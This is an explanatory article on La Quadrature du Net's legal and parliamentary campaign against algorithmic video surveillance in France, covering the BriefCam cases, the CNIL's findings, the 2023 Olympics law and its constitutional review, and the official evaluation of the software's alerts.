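# La Quadrature du Net's campaign against algorithmic video surveillance in France and the exemptions in the EU AI Act

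## What algorithmic video surveillance is, and the fight over cities that used it without a law

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that automatically analyses images from surveillance cameras to detect, classify or search for people, objects or events. The French term is *vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (VSA), though the state prefers the term *vidéoprotection*. French police investigators have used such software since 2015, and at least one local authority has used it since 2016. No French law dealt with it until 2023, when Parliament authorised a temporary experiment ahead of the Paris Olympics. The experiment covers live analysis where there is a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. It does not allow a town to detect illegal parking, or to search last week's recordings for a man with a red bag.

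La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association founded in 2008, has fought VSA in the courts and in Parliament, which it asked in 2023 for an outright ban. It takes the same position on facial recognition. *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), reissued after the justice minister announced the use of facial recognition on participants in a protest movement, rejects any improvement of the legal framework and demands prohibition. The demand for a ban is a little awkward to combine with the association's case in court, where its best argument has usually been that no law authorises the software, because a government that loses on that argument can pass such a law.

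### How the software works

Municipal staff watch a town's cameras from a control room, with more screens than they can follow. Algorithmic video surveillance (VSA) automates part of this work. In *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier for members of Parliament, La Quadrature du Net explains how a developer builds it.

A video is a series of images, and each image is a grid of coloured pixels. To train a model to detect scooters, for example, a developer collects a very large number of images and labels each one according to whether it contains a scooter. Counterexamples matter as much as examples, so the collection also needs pictures of cyclists. From the labelled images, a machine-learning program derives features, which are statistical regularities in the pixels that tend to go with the label. A person can choose the features in simple cases,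 but for something as complicated as recognising people, the program usually extracts them itself. Some of these features may be regularities that no human would notice, or accidents of the training images, such as a recurring background colour. The finished model computes the same features from the camera feed and uses them to sort what is in the picture into the categories it has learned.

The town can use the result in two ways. In live mode, the software sends an alert. Nice, for example, set up a system that notified the municipal police when vehicles stopped illegally in front of school entrances during opening hours. In search mode, an officer queries recordings, for instance to find every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers filmed in one area over the past 24 hours. Some products also condense hours of footage into a few minutes by keeping only the passages likely to interest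 the police.

La Quadrature du Net maintains that live alerts and later searches are technically the same, because the same settings pick out the "suspicious" event or person in both. That seems right as a description of the software, but the CNIL, the French data protection authority, makes a legal distinction between them. Much of the argument over French cities has been about where that distinction lies.

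Neither mode needs to analyse faces. Facial recognition measures a face and compares it with others, often in a database of known people, whereas VSA can follow someone by their coat, bag, build or way of moving. The two are easy to confuse because one product may offer both. BriefCam, the Israeli software at the centre of most of the French cases, has filters for clothing, colour, size and sex, and offers facial recognition under a separate licence.

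### Technopolice

La Quadrature began documenting these systems in 2019 through Technopolice, a campaign that works with local groups to record and contest police surveillance technology in French towns. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) reported that the systems had spread markedly. Marseille was working with the contractor SNEF to detect "abnormal" behaviour. Suresnes, outside Paris, had let the company XXII train its algorithms on the town's population. Roubaix, like many other towns, had added BriefCam to its cameras and could use it to follow people.

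Most of the evidence is paperwork that somebody had to request. *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*, by La Quadrature's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2025), lists the exhibits in the case against Moirans, a town in the Isère. A trade association's 2020 guide named Moirans as a customer of a BriefCam reseller. On 25 July 2020 a resident, Bastien Le Querrec, filed a public records request for documents about the town's cameras and BriefCam. He obtained the technical specifications of the camera contract and minutes of the installation meetings. The mayor refused to hand over the software's manual, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had already put an English version online. The mayor's letters to the commission that handles disputes over such requests also became exhibits. Another exhibit, a CNIL letter to the Paris transport operator RATP,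 came from Technopolice's public database of the material it collects.

By then the association had won one court case, over facial recognition. It had sued in February 2019 with the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (the Human Rights League), a parents' federation and a teaching union (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). The suit stopped planned trials at two high schools in Nice and Marseille, according to Biometric Update's *French high court rules against biometric facial recognition use in high schools*.

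### What the law said about cameras

French law regulates ordinary cameras in some detail. In *La vidéoprotection*, a guide for mayors, Delescluse and Conerardy (2026) list eleven purposes for which a public authority may film the street, from traffic control to preventing assaults in exposed places. The prefect, the state's representative in the département, authorises each system for a renewable five-year term. They also write that the administrative courts do not consider the argument that cameras fail to prevent or solve crime. La Quadrature made that argument at length to Parliament, but in court it has had to challenge the legality of the surveillance instead.

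The code that lists the eleven purposes does not mention automated analysis. Cities took this as permission, reasoning that the cameras and purposes stayed the same and only the tool had improved. The CNIL disagreed. *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance* (Conerardy and Estanol, 2024) summarises its July 2022 position that "augmented" cameras carry new risks and that the rules for ordinary cameras cannot simply be extended to them. Using them for policing seemed to require a specific statute. The CNIL did not treat all such cameras as biometric, a category that French and EU law forbids in principle, because in its view many are not meant to identify a unique person.

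### BriefCam and the emergency suits of 2023

On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had been using BriefCam since 2015, and that more than a hundred towns had equipped their municipal police with it. The CNIL announced an inquiry the next day. Within a week several organisations had gone to court. The first ruling came in a case in Normandy, in which La Quadrature was not a claimant.

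That case concerned Cœur Côte Fleurie, a grouping of municipalities on the Normandy coast. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the magistrates' union Syndicat de la magistrature and the trade union federation Solidaires filed one claim; a civil liberties association and the lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France filed another. They used an emergency procedure in which a judge has 48 hours to rule and the claimant must show both urgency and a serious, manifestly illegal breach of a fundamental freedom. The grouping did not appear, so nobody contested the claim that its software could pick people out by height, skin colour, age, sex, clothing and gait and then track them. In its own press release, the grouping had said it relied on BriefCam daily to advance investigations.

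On 22 November the judge of the Tribunal administratif de Caen (2023) found that the grouping was operating outside any legal framework and had not shown that less intrusive means would fail. He ordered it to erase the personal data within five days, except for one copy that the CNIL would hold under seal. The claimants had asked him to stop all use of the software.

The grouping appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and this time explained that it used BriefCam to look for number plates after the fact in investigations and to produce mobility statistics without viewing the images. Carrying out the Caen order had also damaged the software and left it unusable for weeks. On 21 December 2023, as Conerardy and Estanol recount, the Conseil d'État annulled the order for lack of urgency, partly because the CNIL had announced its own checks. It did not need to decide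 whether the software was lawful. CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*, a technical report the grouping had commissioned in the meantime, lists facial recognition among BriefCam's functions.

Two parallel suits failed at first instance. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme was among the claimants in Nice (Tribunal administratif de Nice, 2023), where the city said it had tried BriefCam at certain events, no longer used it and had never activated the biometric licence. Roubaix said it only searched for number plates, after the fact and at the request of investigators. According to Conerardy and Estanol, the Lille court accepted that this was not processing of personal data under the EU directive on police data. That is hard to follow, because a number plate leads to the vehicle's registered keeper, and the French system of fining drivers by camera depends on that link.

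Conerardy and Estanol attribute the failures to a lack of proof that anyone had switched on the biometric functions. On that reading, a city could keep BriefCam as long as it left facial recognition off.

### The CNIL's answer

The CNIL took a year to report. It inspected four interior ministry services and eight towns, and published its conclusions on 5 December 2024 in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État*. It found no operational live analysis of street images by the police or gendarmerie, but some investigators had searched recordings with such software since 2015. The CNIL considered this legal because the software could count as a *logiciel de rapprochement judiciaire*, a category in the code of criminal procedure for programs that help investigators connect pieces of evidence. Only judicial police officers may use these programs, with a magistrate's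 authorisation in each case.

The ministry had treated BriefCam as part of that category only since 2023, and it sent some of the compliance documents years late or not at all, so the CNIL gave it formal notice to supply them. The CNIL also learned that officers had used facial recognition in one investigation, after a software update added the function. The ministry had to remove or disable it.

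The eight towns were doing different things. Automatic detection of apparent offences or "abnormal" events, such as a crowd forming, was forbidden in principle. Towns could count pedestrians and cyclists if they informed people properly. They could also search recordings to answer a judicial request if the request called for it and the system was secure, but municipal officers could not run such searches on their own initiative. Six of the eight towns received formal notices.

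La Quadrature saw this as a rescue of the police. The practical effect was large, because towns most often say they use BriefCam to answer judicial requests.

### Moirans

The Moirans case tested that defence. Le Querrec and La Quadrature had sued on 5 August 2021, more than two years before the Disclose report. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme and the two unions of magistrates and lawyers joined in support in 2024. The town had started using BriefCam in 2019 without ever taking a formal decision. The software analysed recordings from 38 cameras, mainly to deal with dumped rubbish and damaged street furniture and to read number plates. It also served the gendarmerie under an agreement with the state.

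Days before the hearing, the CNIL filed observations saying that it was "acceptable" for a town to base such searches on the rules for judicial requests. The court postponed the hearing by two weeks. In his reply, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argued that those rules only oblige a town to hand over the images it holds. Searching them for a suspect is investigative work, he said, and a town has no investigative powers. He also argued that BriefCam could not count as a *logiciel de rapprochement judiciaire*, because the code reserves those programs for the national police, the gendarmerie and a tax investigation service, and they exist to compare criminals' methods, whereas BriefCam sorts people by appearance. He added that a transport security bill then before Parliament had, until the committee stage, contained an article letting the rail company SNCF and the RATP run exactly this kind of search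 on judicial request, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. That is some evidence for his view, but legislators do sometimes spell out powers that already exist, so his argument from the wording of the code looks stronger.

He also argued that the filters process biometric data, which the law defines as data produced by specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. La Quadrature considers that singling someone out from a crowd counts as unique identification, even without a name. The CNIL did not think that searching recordings by appearance met the definition.

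On 24 January 2025, the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) annulled the decision of the mayor of Moirans and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam at once. The town had argued that it processed no personal data because facial recognition was inactive and it used only one of BriefCam's three modules. The judges answered that images of an identifiable person are personal data however the town uses the software. The module in use, "Review", could filter people by sex, size and clothing and follow someone from camera to camera by "similarity of appearance", which was separate processing from filming. The judges held that analysis on that scale needs particular safeguards for privacy. Moirans had defined no explicit purpose for BriefCam and had set no rules on the types of data, the area, the duration or how the public would be informed. The prefect's authorisation covered the cameras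 but not the algorithms. The court refused the daily penalty of €1,024 that the claimants wanted and awarded them €1,000 each.

The judgment is narrower than La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* suggests. The article presents it as directly contradicting the CNIL and condemning the software even for judicial investigations. But after finding that purpose and safeguards were missing, the judges expressly declined to examine the other arguments, including the biometric question and the town's lack of investigative powers. They mentioned the gendarmerie's use of the software but drew no separate conclusion from it. A town with carefully drafted rules could still have hoped to do better than Moirans. The court did reject the defence that facial recognition was switched off, though this was the decision of only one court.

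Six months earlier, La Quadrature had won a related case on a broader ground. In a judgment that is now final, the Orléans administrative court annulled the city's contract for microphones that analysed street sounds alongside the cameras, because no legal basis existed. La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance* concludes from the ruling that a tool's usefulness to the police does not make it lawful.

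### Marseille, Nice and the stations

La Quadrature's first big municipal target had been Marseille, where it lost. The city signed a contract with SNEF in November 2018 for "intelligent" video protection. In the summer of 2020, La Quadrature asked the city to cancel the contract, got no reply and sued in December. The new municipal majority had promised a moratorium on video surveillance, but Marsactu's *La ville de Marseille développe la vidéosurveillance intelligente malgré son moratoire* reported that the city had never stopped preparing the system, according to the city's own lawyer.

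In its defence, the city made nearly all the arguments that towns make about VSA. It said that the processing served the public interest, assisted the judicial authorities and involved no biometric data. It said that the software only helped staff to decide, and that the municipal police alone judged what they saw. It added that the software was still being tested, on some fifty cameras cut off from the main network, with images erased within ten days.

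The Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2023) dismissed the suit on 2 June 2023. It accepted that operators still watched the images and that SNEF therefore exercised no police power. It said little on the substance. An outsider who asks a court to end a public contract may raise only a few arguments, chiefly that continuing the contract would be manifestly against the general interest. The court found that a system still being tested did not meet that standard, even assuming its data processing was excessive. La Quadrature appealed. In Moirans it challenged the decision to use the software rather than challenging a contract, which let it raise privacy arguments that the Marseille judges did not have to consider.

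The most far-reaching ruling came in a case to which La Quadrature was not a party. After an inspection in April 2023, the CNIL required Nice to submit its school-gate system for an opinion, and in May 2025 it concluded that current legislation did not permit the system. Nice sued the CNIL, and on 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026) rejected the city's claim. The court held that the code on video protection allows cameras in the street but does not mention systematic, automated analysis of their images, that this omission cannot be taken as permission, and that no other provision allows such analysis. Nice had also argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, but this did not change the outcome.

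The ruling concerned a mild use of the technology, in which software detected badly parked cars and alerted a police officer. If even this use requires a statute, so do systems that watch people, even when a human makes the final decision. The ruling also goes further than the Moirans judgment, since the authorisation has to come from national law and a town cannot provide it through its own rules. It is less clear whether the ruling covers searches of recordings on judicial request, because the Conseil d'État was considering continuous live detection and the CNIL finds the legal basis for those searches in the code of criminal procedure.

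Railway stations raised the same question outside town halls. La Quadrature took trials of VSA in stations to the CNIL in 2024.

### Shops

Private shops are the other large market. Veesion, a French company, sells software that analyses customers' movements on supermarket cameras to catch shoplifters. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found this kind of software illegal, but shops are still installing it in large numbers.

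Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's camp, introduced a bill to legalise it. In the Assemblée nationale report on the bill, the rapporteur conceded that worries about rapid private deployment were legitimate. He had the bill rewritten in committee to include the safeguards of the Olympics experiment, and presented it as a chance to measure how useful the technology is to shopkeepers. The bill then stalled. In 2026 Midy tried to add its contents to the law extending the Olympics experiment, but the joint committee of the two chambers dropped his amendment. La Quadrature now asks customers who see a notice about such software to tell the manager that it is illegal and to complain to the CNIL.

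## The 2023 Olympics law: Parliament, the Constitutional Council and the first deployments

Parliament passed the first French law on VSA in the spring of 2023, as part of a bill on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games. The provision, Article 7 of the bill and Article 10 of the final law, allowed an experiment with live alerts at large events until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

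### What Article 10 allowed

According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the official commentary on the ruling that later upheld the law, the software could analyse images from surveillance cameras that prefects had already authorised and from cameras on drones and other aircraft. It could do so in and around event venues, in public transport vehicles and stations, and on the roads leading to them.

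Only sporting, recreational or cultural events qualified, and only if their size or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A risk to property was not enough. The government later explained that this definition excluded workers' demonstrations and political, trade union or religious gatherings, but could include open-air concerts and Christmas markets.

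The software could look only for "predetermined events", which the government would list by decree after consulting the CNIL. When it detected one in real time, it could alert the police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, the municipal police or the security staff of the SNCF and the RATP. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Article 10 also ruled out facial recognition, biometric identification systems, any processing of biometric data, and automatic links with other files of personal data.

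Each use needed an order from the prefect or, in Paris, the police prefect. The order had to give reasons and name the event, the area, the duration and the body responsible for the processing. It could last a month at most and could be renewed while the conditions still held. The authorities had to inform the public in advance, unless circumstances prevented it or doing so would defeat the purpose. The state could write the software itself, commission it or buy it, and could keep a sample of footage for up to twelve months to train it.

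The government justified the measure by arguing that there were too many cameras to watch live. Its impact study counted 3,762 cameras belonging to the Paris police prefecture in 2020, and another 37,800 owned by other bodies that the prefecture also relied on. The study's main example was a bag abandoned near a venue, which software might report before a patrol or an operator happened to notice it.

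### The January 2023 dossier and the government's answers

In a dossier for members of Parliament dated 21 January 2023, La Quadrature asked them to delete the article. It argued on legal grounds that VSA processes biometric data because it analyses bodies and behaviour, that the police may process such data only where strictly necessary, and that nobody had shown the Games made it necessary. It also argued that if Parliament permitted the technology one use at a time, each with its own safeguards, general use would follow.

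The government gave its fullest reply in *Observations du Gouvernement* (Gouvernement français, 2023), a brief it filed on 10 May 2023 in the constitutional review of the law. It was answering the deputies who had challenged the law, but they had made many of the same points as La Quadrature du Net.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about biometric data. The dossier uses the same EU definition as the Moirans case, which covers bodily and behavioural characteristics. La Quadrature du Net counts posture, gait, gestures and clothing among these. It also argues that singling someone out amounts to unique identification, citing guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, a system that recognises shopping-centre visitors by their physical characteristics in order to follow them performs biometric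 identification. La Quadrature du Net adds that an alert exists so that an officer can act on somebody, and that the software therefore at least makes later identification possible.

The government answered that the software would flag events and situations, never individuals, and that detecting an abandoned object, a crowd movement or a fire does not require identifying anyone.

Much of this dispute is about a definition. Both sides accepted that the software would examine images of people, but for the government, identification means recognising a particular individual, not just picking a person out of a scene. The European guidelines support La Quadrature's position where software follows the same person from camera to camera, as BriefCam could in Moirans. They offer less support where a program detects that somebody has fallen but keeps no description of them, and none where it detects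 smoke. The dossier also mentions amendments to the EU's draft AI Act that would have created a separate category for bodily data that does not identify anyone uniquely. La Quadrature presents them as a way to end a sterile debate, but they also suggest that the existing definition did not clearly cover such data.

La Quadrature also argued that a machine-learning model selects its own features, so its designers cannot be sure that it ignores gait, clothing or skin colour. The government replied that software which identifies nobody cannot distinguish between people by origin, sex, age or dress. But a detector can raise more false alerts about one group than another without identifying anyone. The government's stronger argument was that Article 10 required representative training data and measures against bias.

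If the data are biometric, the police must meet a test of strict necessity, which La Quadrature takes to mean that less intrusive means would not be enough. The dossier cites cases where similar reasoning had worked. The CNIL had found that the high schools in Nice and Marseille could secure their entrances without facial recognition. It had also warned the northern town of Valenciennes that the town had not documented any alternative to its VSA. In December 2020, in a case La Quadrature brought, the Conseil d'État had found that the interior minister had not shown why the police needed drones to keep demonstrations safe.

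The government did not try to meet that test. It argued that the experiment caused no intrusion of its own, because the cameras were already filming and control rooms were already receiving the images, and that any loss of privacy came from earlier laws. Its fallback argument, which describes the purpose of VSA more accurately, was that the software might lead staff to view images they had always been entitled to view but in practice never did, and that if this affected privacy, the safeguards were sufficient.

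The dossier objected that the impact study never showed that conventional security would fail, and that no public research showed that VSA worked. The impact study asserted that only an algorithm could report an abandoned bag in real time, while the government's brief said only that the experiment would confirm or refute the expected benefit. Uncertainty about whether VSA is useful is a reasonable ground for a trial, but it makes it harder to call VSA strictly necessary, so the dispute again depends on whether the data are biometric.

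The last step, from permitted uses to general use, is a forecast. La Quadrature pointed out that Parliament had made other temporary measures permanent, including state-of-emergency powers and the "black boxes" with which intelligence services scan communications data. It also argued that approving a list of uses in advance reverses the burden of proof, since the people filmed have to show afterwards that they were harmed. It did not trust safeguards, because towns had installed VSA despite them. In October 2022 the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, had conceded at a Senate hearing that the towns' systems were illegal, but had not called on the towns to stop using them.

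The government replied that the purposes were narrow, that a court could review every order, and that a permanent scheme could go through constitutional review again. La Quadrature did not want these safeguards strengthened, even by giving the CNIL more power. It compared VSA to cloning, which lawmakers had chosen to ban.

### The campaign in Parliament

On 7 March 2023, 38 organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and two football supporters' associations, sent the deputies ARTICLE 19's *Lettre de la société civile aux députés français*. La Quadrature did not sign, although the letter makes the same argument about biometric data and cites the same European guidelines. The signatories warned that France would become the first EU state to explicitly legalise this kind of surveillance. They also feared that software might treat begging or standing around in a group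 as "atypical", which would fall hardest on homeless, poor or disabled people. Ten days later, 41 members of the European Parliament sent the Assembly their own letter opposing the measure.

Deputies repeatedly asked which events the software would detect. The bill did not say, and the government's side answered by pointing to the CNIL. La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution extérieure* (2023) quotes the exchanges. Darmanin told the Assembly on 22 March that the CNIL would act as a counterweight and prevent abuse. The next day Sacha Houlié, who chaired the law committee, said that deputies might doubt the government but could not doubt the CNIL. Neither answer guaranteed much, because the CNIL could only give an opinion on the decree, and the government was free to disregard that opinion.

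Opponents tabled amendments to delete the article, limit the experiment to the Games and impose a ten-year moratorium, but all of them failed. The Assembly adopted the article on 23 March by 59 votes to 14, and the whole bill on 28 March by 400 to 73. Neither figure is a very good measure of support for VSA, because few deputies vote on single articles and the bill also covered doping tests, stadium security and many other matters. Parliament gave its final approval on 12 April.

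### The Constitutional Council

Sixty deputies can refer a newly passed law to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) before it takes effect. Deputies mainly from the left-wing party La France insoumise and the Greens referred the Olympics law on 17 April. La Quadrature could not refer the law, but anyone may send the Council a written argument, known as an outside contribution, without becoming a party to the case. La Quadrature sent one on 19 April with the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the Syndicat de la magistrature, the Syndicat des avocats de France and CREIS-Terminal, an association of researchers who study computing and society. A group of foreign and international NGOs sent a separate one.

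The contribution by La Quadrature and its partners raised five objections to Article 10:

- Nobody had produced a study showing that the software could reveal a risk of terrorism or serious violence, or that existing security was insufficient.
- Constant analysis of everyone's behaviour destroyed the very substance of privacy and free movement, since the only way to escape it was to stay out of public space.
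- The intrusion was disproportionate, given the number of people filmed, the sensitivity of the data and the opacity of the models.
- Parliament had left the government to define the "predetermined events", although the constitution requires Parliament itself to settle such matters.
- Private companies would in effect decide what counted as abnormal in the street, and the Council had ruled in 2011 that the state may not delegate general surveillance of public space to them.

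The contribution's objection about proportionality drew on a German Constitutional Court judgment of 16 February 2023 on police data-analysis software. The court had treated automated analysis as an intrusion separate from the original data collection, because it produces new knowledge about people.

The argument about biometric data was harder to use before the Constitutional Council because it rests on EU law, and the Council does not review statutes against EU law or treaties. The contribution acknowledged this and could only invite the Council to draw on European case law.

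The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld Article 10 but rejected the government's main argument. It accepted that the software does not change how cameras collect images, but held that systematic, automated analysis considerably increases the amount and precision of the information that the authorities can extract from them, so the law must provide particular safeguards for privacy. The official commentary calls this wording new and states that permission to film does not make later analysis harmless. Twenty months later, the Grenoble court used much the same reasoning in ruling against Moirans.

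The Council found the safeguards in Article 10 sufficient. It held that the law pursued a legitimate aim, preventing threats to public order, and limited the software to events with particular risks of serious harm. A prefect had to find each use proportionate, and a judge could suspend the prefect's order. The software only drew attention to a situation, and people remained in control of it throughout. The Council also accepted the end date because the experiment was never meant only for the Games.

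The Council also let Parliament leave the list of events to a decree, on two conditions. The government had to choose events that really could indicate a risk of terrorism or serious violence, and had to make sure that software could detect them without biometric data. The Council repeated the definition based on unique identification but did not say whether recognising a fall or a fight meets it. It thus accepted the ban on biometric data in Article 10 as written and left the government to ensure compliance.

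The Council said little or nothing about two of La Quadrature's objections. It did not ask whether ordinary policing would have sufficed, and it did not discuss the role of private software companies under Article 10, which the deputies had not raised against that article.

The Council made one interpretive reservation, meaning that it held a provision constitutional only if read in a stated way. Under Article 10, a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation when the conditions for it no longer hold. The Council ruled that the prefect must end it immediately. If an organiser cancels a concert, for example, the prefect cannot let the software run until the authorisation expires. This was a small gain for the opponents, since the government had already written in its brief that the prefect was obviously obliged to act.

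In a passage that mattered more for the future, though it was not a formal reservation, the Council said that Parliament would have to draw conclusions from an evaluation before making the system permanent. Parliament would also have to weigh the loss of privacy against the system's effectiveness in preventing threats to public order. The Council could then review the system's constitutionality again. La Quadrature had argued that a later evaluation could not make up for nearly two years of intrusion, but the Council allowed the experiment.

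### The decree and the first deployments

The law took effect in May 2023, and the decree followed on 28 August. It lists eight events that the software may flag:

- an abandoned object;
- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering or standing in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
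- a crowd movement;
- too great a density of people;
- the outbreak of a fire.

The decree's list is close to the one the government announced to the Constitutional Council in May, with one useful change. The earlier list included one or more people on the ground, which could have covered anyone sleeping on the pavement, whereas the decree requires a fall. The decree does not include begging or standing in a group, although a dense enough group could still trigger an alert. La Quadrature's objection to the method still applies, because software has to analyse how bodies move to detect a fall or a person walking the wrong way.

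The interior ministry chose four suppliers: Wintics, Videtics, ChapsVision and Orange Business. The first trial took place in March 2024 around two Depeche Mode concerts at the Accor Arena in Paris and served to adjust the software rather than police the audience. In April the Paris police prefect authorised the SNCF and the RATP to use Wintics's software in stations around a Black Eyed Peas concert and a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Lyon.

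Prefects published such orders just before the software went live, which left opponents little time to sue. An ordinary action for annulment takes far longer than the few days that some orders lasted. The emergency procedure is faster, but the claimant must first find the order and work out what is wrong with that particular use. The claimant must also show urgency, which the BriefCam case from Normandy had shown to be difficult. A judge cannot suspend an order that has already expired. The Constitutional Council had counted access to an emergency judge among the safeguards, but this offered little protection against orders lasting a few days.

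La Quadrature is not known to have challenged the decree or any prefect's order in court. Late publication could explain why it did not challenge the orders, but not why it did not challenge the decree, which applied to the whole experiment and was open to challenge before the Conseil d'État for two months. The Conseil d'État would also have been a better place for the argument about biometric data because, unlike the Constitutional Council, it can review whether a decree complies with EU law.

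## The official evaluation and the extensions to 2027 and 2030

The Olympics law required an evaluation before the experiment ended on 31 March 2025. When the evaluators reported in January 2025, the software had run at 33 events and had led to very few interventions. Parliament has since extended the experiment twice, and it now runs until 31 December 2030.

### The Vigouroux committee

The government appointed Christian Vigouroux to chair the evaluation committee as an independent figure. Thirteen other members were also independent: two deputies, two senators, two data protection specialists chosen by the head of the CNIL, two technologists, four people Vigouroux proposed for their knowledge of civil liberties, and the mayor of a town that had not taken part. Another ten members represented the police, the gendarmerie, the SNCF, the RATP, the city of Cannes and other public bodies with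 an interest in the system. These users supplied the statistics, and the committee consulted them before choosing its indicators. Members also visited control rooms during the Games, at football matches and on New Year's Eve.

The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers deployments from April to December 2024 on about 800 cameras at about 70 sites. The Paris police prefecture, the SNCF, the RATP and Cannes were the only bodies that used the software. The first three used Wintics's product, Cannes used Videtics's, and nobody used ChapsVision's. The evaluation therefore mostly tests Wintics's software.

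The Games were also a poor place to test the software, because Paris had so many police, soldiers and security guards that an algorithm could add little. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, members found a camera watching a side entrance where police officers were already checking everyone. The SNCF left the software off in the stations near the Stade de France because it had enough staff there. The police prefecture mostly used fewer than ten cameras per site and kept performance statistics only during the Paralympics, not the Olympics.

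### What the software detected

The table shows the main figures the operators gave the Comité d'évaluation. An alert is false if the software misread the scene. The operators defined "useful" differently. The RATP counted alerts that staff passed to a command post, while the SNCF counted objects worth checking.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 11 |
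| Entry into a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | no figure |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 | 21 |
| Too dense a crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 1 |
| Too dense a crowd | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | no figure |
| Wrong direction | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | no figure |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | no figure |
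| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | no figure |

The police said that 55 of their 431 detections led the command room to act, but did not break this number down by type.

According to the SNCF's figures, 168 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects (62%) were false. In 94 of these, the software had mistaken station furniture for luggage, and in 35 it had reacted to reflections, puddles or light. The other 102 alerts were technically correct, but 81 of them were for cleaning equipment that was unattended but didn't need checking. That left 21 alerts worth checking, none of which led to an intervention. The software's success rate is therefore 38% if all technically correct alerts count, or 8% if only those worth checking do. Neither figure accounts for the number of bags the software missed, which the committee found difficult to measure.

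The committee repeats the SNCF's statement that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but the true share was at most 78%. The SNCF had 233 false intrusion alerts across its six events, and only 179 of its intrusion alerts, true or false, came from outside the Olympics, so at least 54 of the false ones came from the Olympics. Adding the 168 false object alerts gives at least 222 errors among the 989 alerts.

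The low error rates for crowds also need careful interpretation, because operators often set the threshold high, for example at more than five people per square metre, to avoid sending their staff too many alerts. The RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

Other detectors did not work. Fire detectors confused flames with vehicle lights and illuminated signs. Only Cannes tried to detect weapons, and at its film festival in May the software reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, while missing some guns carried by police officers. It also once mistook the pavement for a fallen person. The system produced 37,194 alerts of all kinds during the festival, and none required sending an officer.

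More troublingly, the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. Civil society groups had warned in 2023 that the software would harm such people most.

The committee said the software led to an extremely low number of interventions that would not have happened without it. The police prefecture had one, when somebody entered a closed area on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. The SNCF had seven, including tests before the Games. The RATP referred 62 cases to its security command post, and a few led to interventions. In Cannes, officers went to the Christmas market to check a weapon and found a blunt katana won at a funfair stall.

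The Comité d'évaluation described the operational benefit as "limited but real". It was clearest where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly, as at Vaires-sur-Marne. The committee found that the system, as it stood, was not harmful to civil liberties in its design or use. It noted that people disputed whether detecting a silhouette involves biometric data, but accepted the practice for the time being. It criticised the public notices as too small and vague. During the Olympics, only 32 people opened the SNCF's web page about the experiment.

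### La Quadrature's critique

Members of the committee met La Quadrature on 3 June 2024, before the Games. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the association objected to the method because the state was treating the experiment as a sandbox, a protected space for trying out a product, which took the evaluation outside the framework of fundamental rights. It wanted the committee to consider what the systems cost, whether anyone needed them, who would be liable for mistakes and what it meant to process data about people's bodies. It also called the exercise hypocritical, because the state was already planning to make the system permanent.

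The complaint about the framework was only partly correct. The committee devoted a chapter to civil liberties, covering discrimination, freedom of movement and the European rules on data protection and AI. But it mainly examined whether the operators had followed the law. La Quadrature had long demanded a study of alternatives to the software, but the committee considered this outside its task and did not do it.

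The suspicion that the experiment would become permanent had better support. On 25 September 2024, four months before the committee reported, the Paris police prefect, Laurent Nuñez, told deputies that he was very much in favour of renewing the experiment and would push for it.

La Quadrature's demand for a ban does not depend on how well the software works. By that reasoning, a detector that never made a mistake would be no more acceptable, and might be worse, because the police would use it more. The association still cites the poor results, and in 2026 it pointed out that the committee had criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness. This is consistent with its demand as long as the results serve only to show that the surveillance is unnecessary. It is risky, though, because readers persuaded by the error rates in 2025 may change their minds when the software improves.

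In its activity report for 2024, La Quadrature du Net (2025) said it had struggled to influence political decisions in recent years and had therefore put most of its energy into a public campaign. It distributed posters and a brochure, and asked residents to confront their local councillors under the slogan "Pas de VSA dans ma ville" (No VSA in my town).

### Why poor results became a reason to continue

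The Vigouroux committee refused to say whether Parliament should end the experiment, extend it or make it permanent. It considered this a political choice, and wrote that such a narrow trial could not establish the general value of AI in video surveillance.

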